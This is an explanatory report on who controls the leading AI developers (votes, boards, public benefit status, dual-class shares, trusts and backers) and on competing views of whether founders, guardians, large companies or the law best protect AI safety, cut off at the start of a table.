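# Who controls the leading AI developers, and what a change of control would mean for safety

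## What it means to control an AI company

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does. It usually comes from votes or from the right to choose the directors who oversee the chief executive. It can also come from a veto over certain decisions, or from supplying money and machines that the company could not replace in time. Control matters for AI safety because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their safety promises are mostly company policy, which whoever controls the company can change.

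The companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI arm of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns. Each has published some form of safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them.

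### Value, votes and the other things people call ownership

News reports often say that a large technology company "owns" 14% or 27% of an AI developer. The percentage is nearly always the technology company's share of any profits the developer pays out, and of the price if somebody buys the whole developer. Voting rights and the right to choose directors are separate from that share.

Osprey AI, an invented company, shows how ownership can differ from control. It is worth $10 billion, divided into 1,000 shares. A cloud computing company holds 300 of them, worth $3 billion, but they carry no votes. Staff and investors hold the other 700, which carry one vote each and together elect two of Osprey's five directors. A retired judge holds one additional share, which elects the other three directors but has no claim on profits and would fetch nothing in a sale.

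Osprey finishes a model that its own testers think is dangerous. The cloud company has $3 billion at stake and wants the model released because it plans to sell it to its customers, but it has no vote on the release or on the choice of directors. The investors' two directors want to release the model. The judge, whose share is worth nothing, has three directors on the board, and they block the release.

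If Osprey's charter also required a majority of employees to consent to any merger, the employees could block a merger but could not order the company to do anything. A veto's value depends on which decisions it covers, and this one would not help someone worried about a model release.

Last, suppose Osprey also trains its models on computers rented from the cloud company, which can switch them off under the contract if Osprey misses a payment. If Osprey does miss one, the cloud company still has no votes, but the directors will listen to it carefully because it can now stop the training.

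Investors can own a large share of an AI company without controlling it. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, according to prospectus figures collected in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together they held 28% of the company's value but had no vote on general matters. A single share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, and another single share lets a trust elect most of the board.

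Control over money and computing power is harder to measure because it is set out in contracts. Suppliers that have invested in Anthropic also have rights over when it can draw certain financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. At OpenAI, some of the terms have been reported. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The condition transfers no voting rights, but it gives OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to go public. Fortune reported that, until October 2025, a term from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft also restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. Such rights were part of what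 Microsoft received in return for supplying the expensive computing power OpenAI needed.

### Directors, benefit corporations and shares with extra votes

Shareholders seldom run a company themselves. They elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve large transactions. In Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, directors' two main duties are the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests.

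Directors have more room for caution than people tend to assume. Courts rarely second-guess an informed and honest business decision, and a director who delays a dangerous product can argue that a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. Directors have less room when the company is for sale. Under Delaware's 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors who have decided to sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, which makes it hard to turn away a bidder with a better offer but worse safety practices.

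A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, lists three things for its directors to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific purpose, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, became a PBC in October 2025. Lawyers generally read the PBC statute as relaxing the best-price rule, so directors may reject the highest bid for the sake of the public benefit.

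Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation may put the public benefit ahead of shareholders' profits, but nothing forces them to. The statute does not fix how much weight the public benefit gets. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests. Members of the public cannot sue over it, however badly a decision affects them. Since 2020, a company has been able to drop the public benefit form by a simple majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more.

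Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic's public benefit corporation (PBC) status as a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and as a possible reason for some investors to discount the stock. The foundation seems to matter more. OpenAI Group is also a PBC, so the status does not distinguish the two companies, and the foundation can replace every director, which gives it much more power than a legal duty to balance profit against other interests. PBC status changes which interests directors may consider, but other arrangements determine who the directors are.

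Dual-class stock is the most common of those. A company issues two or more kinds of share with different voting power, usually so that founders can sell most of the company and keep most of the votes. Alphabet and Meta both gave their founders shares with ten votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder with 12% of the stock casts 58% of the votes, and keeps a majority as long as the holding stays above one-eleventh. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

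Unlike ten-vote stock, Anthropic's founder share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so the founders would keep that percentage even if they gave away nearly all their ordinary shares and the company issued any number of new ones. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, calls a company in this position a "controlled company" and excuses it from some of the usual rules on independent directors.

A person can also run a company without owning any of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly took no equity when the company restructured, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. His authority comes from the board that appointed him.

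### Who decides about a dangerous model

Roughly four decisions matter most for safety at an AI developer: whether to release a model, whether to pause a training run, how much staff and computing power to give safety work, and whether to change the safety framework. These decisions are made below the level of shareholders.

OpenAI has spelled out the first most clearly. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone standing in for him, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board and sits outside the company's management, can require changes to safety measures or halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with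 California's attorney general sets out that authority.

The answer is less clear at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such a decision to the board. Without such a rule, management would normally decide. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whoever appoints the management, and in turn on the trustees who pick most of the directors. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

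Pausing a training run is usually management's decision too, and it is the least visible of the four because outsiders may never learn that the run had started. Spending on safety is set in the budget, which the chief executive proposes and the board approves. This is probably the easiest place to weaken a commitment without appearing to, because a new controller could reduce safety work by giving the safety teams fewer chips, without repealing anything. Changes to the framework tend to be decided at a higher level. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer proposed amendments, and the board decided on them after consultation with the trust. At Meta these levels are less separate, because Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive and also holds most of the votes.

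Control over safety is therefore indirect. Shareholders, or a trust or foundation in their place, choose directors, who choose a chief executive, who releases models. Those with the formal power to make a decision cannot always make it stick. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to fire him, but four days later, after a revolt among employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence on whether a board can stop a dangerous release. It does suggest that employees and investors can overturn a board's decision without having a vote, if the company cannot do without them, as OpenAI could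 not.

### How control changes hands

People who control a company can sell or merge it, lose control gradually through dilution or departure, or deliberately hand control to someone else.

In a sale, the buyer gets the votes and with them the power to replace the directors, as when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Directors must normally approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so a shareholder who controls a majority of both the board and the votes can refuse one. This is why hostile bids for such companies do not get far. A merger does not always change who is in control. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk controlled both companies before the deal and the combined company after it.

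Dilution happens when a company issues new shares and existing shareholders' portions shrink. A founder with 600 of 1,000 votes has 60%. If the company issues 500 more voting shares to pay for chips, the founder's share falls to 40% and the founder loses the majority. AI developers are unusually exposed to dilution because they raise so much money. OpenAI's $122 billion round of early 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, would give the new investors about 14% of the company if all the money arrives. A 26% stake from before the round would shrink to about 22%.

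The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, held 26% when the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the stake at over $180 billion on the new round's terms, a little more than a fifth of an $852 billion valuation. The Foundation's power over the board did not shrink, because that power rests on special rights rather than the size of its stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Dilution reduces control only for holders whose control depends on how many shares they own. Raising a given sum also dilutes holders less at a higher valuation. The $11 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would reduce existing holders' stakes by less than 1% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new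 funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Control can change faster when founders leave, and nobody has to sell anything. Lichtenberg explains that Anthropic's founder share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders remaining in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that the trust would then run Anthropic.

Handing over control by choice is the rarest kind of change of control, and it is easy to confuse with giving away money. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this transfers no control, since the 50.1% stays where it is. Anthropic did hand over control when it gave the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. How much control it handed over depends on whether anyone can take that power back. Mowshowitz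 notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the handover can be reversed.

### Who controls each developer in December 2026

No single developer is dominant. In November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The same month, the research group Epoch AI found the top two roughly level (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

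Stakes change with every funding round, and some published figures are older than they look. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's annual results, gave the same figure in July 2026. But the shares that diluted the Foundation between those dates should also have diluted Microsoft, unless it bought more, so 27% may now be too high. A stock market listing would settle the question, because OpenAI would have to disclose its large shareholders. It filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). Amazon's share of Anthropic has also changed slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) relies on the preliminary filing, which put Amazon's share 0.1 percentage points higher than the final prospectus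 did. The voting figures below for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds the votes | Who chooses the board | Largest outside holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation; not listed | The Foundation alone has the special votes that decide who sits on the board | The Foundation appoints and can remove every director | Microsoft, about 27% when last reported in July 2026, possibly less now |
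| Anthropic | PBC; listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Seven co-founders, 50.1% of the general vote through one share; holders of ordinary Class A shares, 49.9% | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the general vote elects three | Amazon, 14.6% of the stock, without general votes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin | Index-fund managers, led by Vanguard (2025) |
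| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | Index-fund managers, led by Vanguard (2025) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, since February 2026 | Elon Musk, a majority of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's shareholders, so in effect Musk | Alphabet is among the largest |

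## The main views on who should hold control

People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about who should control its developers: founders, guardians such as a trust or foundation, or a large technology company. Some expect every such arrangement to fail under enough pressure.

### Founders who take the risks seriously

All technology founders like control, but in the finance column *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, Levine (2026) writes that AI founders also hold on to it because they believe they are building something uniquely powerful and dangerous and do not want it to fall into the wrong hands. He half-jokingly identifies those hands as the fund manager BlackRock's. Elon Musk has said he would not feel comfortable "building a robot army here, and then being ousted" on the recommendation of ISS, a firm that advises fund managers on how to vote their shares.

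Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company listed. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing supervoting shares to help insulate Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his co-founders from outside shareholder pressure. Their stakes alone would have given them only limited voting power once the public held shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* linked the plan to Anthropic's long-standing argument that its safety mission needs such protection.

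One view is that founders should hold votes that nobody can take away. Its supporters argue that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and that shareholders with votes will press for speed and replace a chief executive who resists. Delay costs shareholders money, while most of the harm from a reckless release would fall on other people. Supporters also argue that the founders understand the danger better, and care about it more, than anyone the shareholders would choose instead.

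Much depends on the claim about the founders' character, which outsiders can hardly check. The Anthropic co-founders' 80% pledge gives it some support. Share counts that Lichtenberg took from the filing imply they owned roughly 10% of the company between them, so the pledge would leave them with about 2% and much less to gain from rushing. They could still rush for other reasons, such as pride or a wish to beat OpenAI.

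Competition also puts pressure on developers, perhaps more than shareholder votes do, and the founders' votes give them no power over competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause work on models it judged dangerous, so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model as good or better. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) attribute the change to competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*).

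Defenders of founder control have a decent answer. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic reasoned that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to whoever has the weakest protections, and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, largely agreed. A founder whom nobody can fire can also refuse the next concession, while one who depends on shareholders might lose the job for refusing. But this is a narrower claim than their original one. Voting control protects incautious founders from dismissal as well as cautious ones, and it does not reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

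### A few people answerable to nobody

Critics of founder control worry most that a founder will be incautious. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) argues that AI is too consequential for a handful of "founder kings" to govern without accountability to investors or the public. It cites social media companies, where it says founders whom investors could not restrain made decisions that hurt the public and eventually the companies' financial performance. It argues that SpaceX is repeating this pattern with higher stakes, because Musk's ten-vote shares mean that nobody else can dismiss him. It recommends that investors object before AI companies list, while the terms are still open and investors have the most leverage. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, an essay for The Economist, Whitehead (2026) described the SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic offerings as "potentially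 perilous experiments in corporate governance".

In *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) examined SpaceX's plans before its listing and warned that Musk could come to control the company with a very small part of the equity. A controller with little equity bears little of the loss from a bad decision. Take a hypothetical founder who has most of the votes but only 5% of the stock, and who is considering a deal that would cost the company $1 billion but bring the founder $100 million through another business. The founder's share of the loss is $50 million, so the deal leaves the founder $50 million better off and the other shareholders $950 million worse off. With half the stock, the founder's share of the loss would be $500 million, and the founder would reject the deal. Bebchuk and Kastiel add that SpaceX's structure is perpetual and would probably stay in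 place even if it proved highly inefficient.

If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge, they will own an even smaller share of the company than the founder in this example. Their supporters find that reassuring, since people with 2% of the stock would lose little of their own money by putting safety ahead of profit. The same would be true if they sacrificed profit for a bad reason, and outsiders would have little recourse. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. However, if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

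The evidence that founder control hurts companies is weaker than Open MIC suggests. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (Adams, 2026) describes research on the value of dual-class shares as still inconclusive. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter in which dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks over their first three years.

It is also unclear who should get the votes instead. One vote per share would hand many of them to fund managers, whose clients want returns. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with losses to public investors, and a dangerous model that made money would not count as one. The critics can reply that investors are at least numerous and can change their minds, whereas a founder with permanent control would stay in charge even after turning reckless.

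One objection to founder control is that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, whoever directs it will have power over people who never bought a share. Giving the votes back to shareholders would do little about this. *Trusting machines*, an article from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, recounts Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI could become an instrument of domination.

### Guardians with no money at stake

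People who trust neither founders nor investors would rather give final control to someone who gains nothing from an AI model's release. Fried and Reiter call those who hold this control guardians. Guardians choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a company's stated mission.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to put this into practice. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised the company as outside lawyers, presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an answer to the question of whether corporate governance can evolve to keep AI development safe. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety and national security.

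Guardians also have defenders among OpenAI's critics. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a major loss for the public, thinks it kept one crucial rule. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Fried and Reiter break the idea down into three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its investors and staff, that directors chosen by investors will not do so, and that guardians can represent society effectively. They dispute the third. A board can reward a manager for profit because it can measure profit, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay a guardian for it. Investors also cannot vote out a guardian who performs badly. Most critics therefore expect guardians to do too little and let the company put profit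 first. Using an ice cream company as their main example, Fried and Reiter make the more original claim that guardians may do too much.

When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement. The decision cost investors a great deal. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and during the dispute Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the reverse of what the directors wanted.

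Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and the directors gave in. Several researchers known for caution, including Ilya Sutskever, later left to start rival companies, and OpenAI may well have ended up less safe.

Two cases are limited evidence, and the second is doubtful. Safety was apparently not the reason for Altman's dismissal, and nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if those researchers had stayed. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried writes largely about the risk to investors, and he discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. He and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good or bad for society.

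The older complaint, that guardians do too little, is harder to dismiss. Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could remove the trustees without their consent, a power that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The title of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, expresses the same worry. Since the listing, the power to remove the trustees seems to have passed to the founders and employees together.

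Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, which exposes them directly to the temptation of profit. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Supporters of guardians want to strengthen them rather than abandon them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which leaves the work of the Safety and Security Committee to part-time directors. It recommends that OpenAI give the committee staff, money and access to the company's technology. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally requested delays to models, so it has some practical power. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the kill switch when humanity was actually at risk, if only because they would fear public criticism.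 But danger is seldom obvious in advance, and the hardest cases for a guardian will be those in which investors sincerely disagree about the danger.

### A large technology company as a steadying hand

Few people argue openly that Microsoft, Google or Amazon ought to control a leading AI developer. Arguments for tolerating such control are scattered across several sources, and some come from writers who conclude against it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made one such argument during the crisis of November 2023, when he said there would be no OpenAI without Microsoft's deep commitment as a partner in its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, includes the remark.

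His point was that training a leading model takes more computing power than a young company can easily pay for, and that a developer with a rich backer has less need to rush out a product before its next funding round. Venture capital funds may be worse backers. They count on one or two enormous successes, which, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, gives them an incentive to encourage risky strategies.

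A company such as Microsoft also has other businesses to protect. Unilever's losses show that a scandal in a small subsidiary can cost the parent more than the subsidiary is worth, so executives who know this have reason to be careful. Regulators watch the largest companies closely, too. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board because of antitrust concerns, and in 2024 Britain's competition authority began investigating Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic.

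Unilever's conduct is also a good reason to doubt all this. Faced with heavy losses, it overrode the Ben & Jerry's directors whose independence it had agreed to. Large owners have more to lose, but they protect their own value, and in this case the directors guarding the mission threatened that value. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, yet its offer of a job to every OpenAI employee left the directors with little choice. Altman had once said in an interview that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

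*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such backers "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers or employees who have a large interest in future profits and can cripple the company by leaving. Their interest in profits can lead them to favor risk. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can either play safe and keep that value or take a gamble with an even chance of tripling it or losing everything. A supplier owed $10 billion gets paid in full if the developer plays safe, but on average only half if it gambles. A supplier that owns a quarter of the developer has $25 billion with the safe choice and an average of $37.5 billion with the gamble. On this reasoning, a cloud company that only sold computing power would be a steadier partner than one paid in shares.

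Microsoft's defenders can point out that it helped keep a company from falling apart. Since the dismissal was apparently not about a dangerous model, the episode does not show that Microsoft would back a reckless release. Concern for its reputation may well keep a parent company from causing harms that are quick, visible and easy to trace, but it is less likely to prevent slow or unprecedented ones. Competition authorities do not fill this gap, because they examine whether a large company has too much control over a smaller one, not whether a model is safe. Without examples of a large backer slowing a developer down, the argument that such backers are a steadying influence remains mostly a guess about incentives.

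### Why some people trust only the law

Two weeks after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Tallarita drew a harsher conclusion from the affair. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he offered five lessons and "one dire warning". He argued that a company meant to serve society has to constrain its executives as well as its investors, and that the profit motive is hard to contain even then. Directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, because independence alone does not give them one. Making safety profitable would help, as would appointing directors who see the risks differently from AI developers. He wrote of a structure that could withstand the profit motive, "So far, however, no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

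Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives three reasons. The people who design a company's structure also want its investors to make money, so they have little incentive to write an airtight ban on pursuing profit. If one company did write such a ban, investors would prefer rivals with vaguer commitments. And investors without votes can still get around the structure. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, which would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

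The dire warning is about a different failure, in which a board can no longer carry out its decisions. No contract can foresee everything, so corporate governance gives someone the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. But a board's right to shut down an AI system is useless once the system is beyond control. Tallarita therefore wants governments to use the kind of extraordinary controls they apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

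His pessimism draws on what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift," the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They explain it by takeovers. Suppose a scrupulous company's shares trade at $100. A bidder offers $110 because it plans to drop the scruples, and shareholders would count the resulting harm to society as a loss of $20 a share. A single owner who cared about the harm would refuse. But an investor with one share in a million has almost no effect on the outcome, so selling simply brings that investor an extra $10. Because all the investors reason this way, the bidder wins, and directors who foresee such a bid drop the scruples before it happens.

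Hart and Zingales suggested dual-class shares and boards like those of charitable foundations as defences, and AI companies have since used both. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI and Anthropic were guarding against the wrong people, since employees and a supplier defeated OpenAI's board. Companies could tie part of staff pay to safety results, but somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that pay out after three years would not restrain a researcher whose work does its damage decades later. Companies could also borrow on terms that penalise them for abandoning their mission, but too few investors may want to lend that way. The chapter advises citizens who think the threat is serious not to leave the problem to private arrangements. Anthropic's listing has since brought in the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales had in mind, although the founders'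 majority would stop an ordinary takeover.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that society cannot leave AI safety solely to the developers, according to CEIBS. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, points to long experience with companies whose new technologies could both improve lives and cause massive harm. He wants that experience to shape rules inside companies as well as outside them.

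Others have gone to regulators directly. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) is by two members of a coalition that has written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. The coalition wants the regulator to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company fully discloses the risks in its governance. It complains, for example, that OpenAI's articles of incorporation give the foundation authority over safety and security decisions without defining those decisions.

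Outside law also has weaknesses. Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, and that the attorneys general who are meant to hold OpenAI to its mission may lack the will or the means. A law that penalises a company for breaking its own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI has published a second safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and the campaign Not For Private Gain finds it narrower and weaker than the voluntary one. Only the voluntary framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities.

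In his Jotwell review, Gatti suggests that more specific contracts could help by imposing social duties on directors instead of relying on their discretion. He acknowledges that the lawyers who draft such contracts work for managers and investors, so society may have no one representing it in the drafting.

Law has the advantage of applying to competitors. Fried and Reiter expect guardians at one or two companies to do little good, because companies without them will take the profitable opportunities the others give up. Kaplan's complaint about competitors supports the same argument. Law can also keep guardians in place. The foundation kept much of its power in the 2025 restructuring because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, overseen by regulators in Delaware and California, and could not easily discard the foundation.

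### The facts on which the views depend

Four questions of fact divide these views, and evidence can at least narrow each of them.

Both sides of the argument about founders tend to assume that founders' control lasts. If founders usually lose power within a few years of a listing, they are not much of a safeguard or a threat in the long run. Adams found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others, which should make both sides less sure of their assumption. But a founder can give up an executive job and keep voting control, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Alphabet.

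Backers may have influence over a developer even without votes. If they do, Amazon's and Google's lack of general votes at Anthropic matters less than it appears to, and founders with 50.1% of the votes may still have to please their suppliers. The best evidence would be a decision that changed after a backer objected. Anyone who thinks large backers are a steadying influence also needs cases in which the change was towards caution.

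Guardians who never intervene may be content with management, afraid of removal or uninformed, so their inaction is hard to interpret. Delaying a release or replacing a director against management's wishes is clearer evidence that they use their powers, provided the decision stands.

People who trust only the law expect a new controller to drop a company's safety policies once they become expensive, and to keep the commitments a court can enforce. The Ben & Jerry's case partly supports this view. Unilever agreed to an independent board when it bought the company, and the arrangement held for two decades before a costly dispute overwhelmed it. Most of an AI developer's safety framework isn't backed by an agreement of this kind.

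## How often founders keep control of their companies

Most founders who take outside investment stop being chief executive within a few years. Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter led their company's stock market listing. In an interview with Voyles, Wasserman said that 52% of the founder-chief executives in his data had lost the job by the third round of funding, and that nearly three-quarters of those had not chosen to leave.

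*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) starts with more than 18,000 start-ups that first received venture capital between 1990 and 2012, and studies a random sample of those that later listed. It defines "weak" control as a founder being chief executive, and "strong" control as the founders also holding at least 30% of the votes between them. A founder was chief executive at 41% of companies at listing and 21% three years later. Strong control was much rarer, at about 7% of companies at listing and 2.5% three years later.

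A founder who took a first investment from a venture fund had a 0.4% chance of eventually holding strong control of a listed company for three years. The chance was this low mainly because most venture-backed companies, including many of the most successful, are eventually sold to another company. Broughman and Fried found no evidence that founders who earned their investors the highest returns were more likely to keep control.

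Founders who keep control seem to end up with less valuable companies. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) used surveys of 6,130 private American technology and life-science companies from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, so a company whose founders kept both the top job and the board was worth about a third less than one whose founders had given up both. He argues that a growing company needs money and experienced people, and those who supply them want a say in return. One founder in his study, Lew Cirne of Wily Technology, gave investors three of five board seats. They replaced him, and his successor sold the company for $375 million.

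Only 10% to 20% of the companies Wasserman approached each year answered, though he also compared companies with themselves over time, which rules out some other explanations. Cause and effect are still hard to separate. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017), point out that some founders leave because they think their company's prospects are poor, while investors remove others because the company is growing too fast for the founder to manage. A simple comparison of companies with and without their founders mixes these cases.

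### How far the figures apply to AI developers

The older figures probably understate how long the founders of today's AI developers will keep control. Most founders in Broughman and Fried's sample had little voting power by the time their companies listed, but dual-class stock has since become common. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026) counts three companies with dual-class stock among the 61 technology companies that listed in 2004, the year Google did, and 15 among the 31 that listed in 2025.

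Founders have also stayed in charge more often at the most valuable private companies. The newsletter Five Finds found the original founders still running about 82% of American technology start-ups worth at least $1 billion, well above Wasserman's figure of 50% after three years. The count leaves out founders whose companies never reached that value, and it doesn't show what happens after a company lists its shares.

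Founders currently run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, four of the five leading developers. This is weaker evidence that AI founders last than it appears, because a developer whose founders leave tends to drop off the list. Inflection, a start-up, was one of seven leading AI companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight months later, two of its three founders were working for Microsoft.

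If Wasserman is right that founders trade control for resources, AI founders should be giving up more control than almost any others, since few start-ups have needed so much capital. So far, however, their investors, such as Amazon and Google at Anthropic, have provided money without getting many votes. Investors accept such terms when they are competing to invest, and a developer that ran short of cash in a bad year would have to bargain like an ordinary start-up.

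None of this gives a reliable percentage for a particular company. Altman runs OpenAI without votes, so his position resembles that of the founders in the older studies, except that a foundation rather than investors chooses his board. Zuckerberg's position has almost nothing in common with theirs.

### What new shares do to a founder's votes

How well extra votes per share protect a founder's control depends on what kind of shares the company later sells. Suppose the founders own 20 of a company's 100 shares. Their shares carry ten votes each and the other 80 carry one, so the founders cast 200 of 280 votes.

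| What the company does | Founders' share of the stock | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
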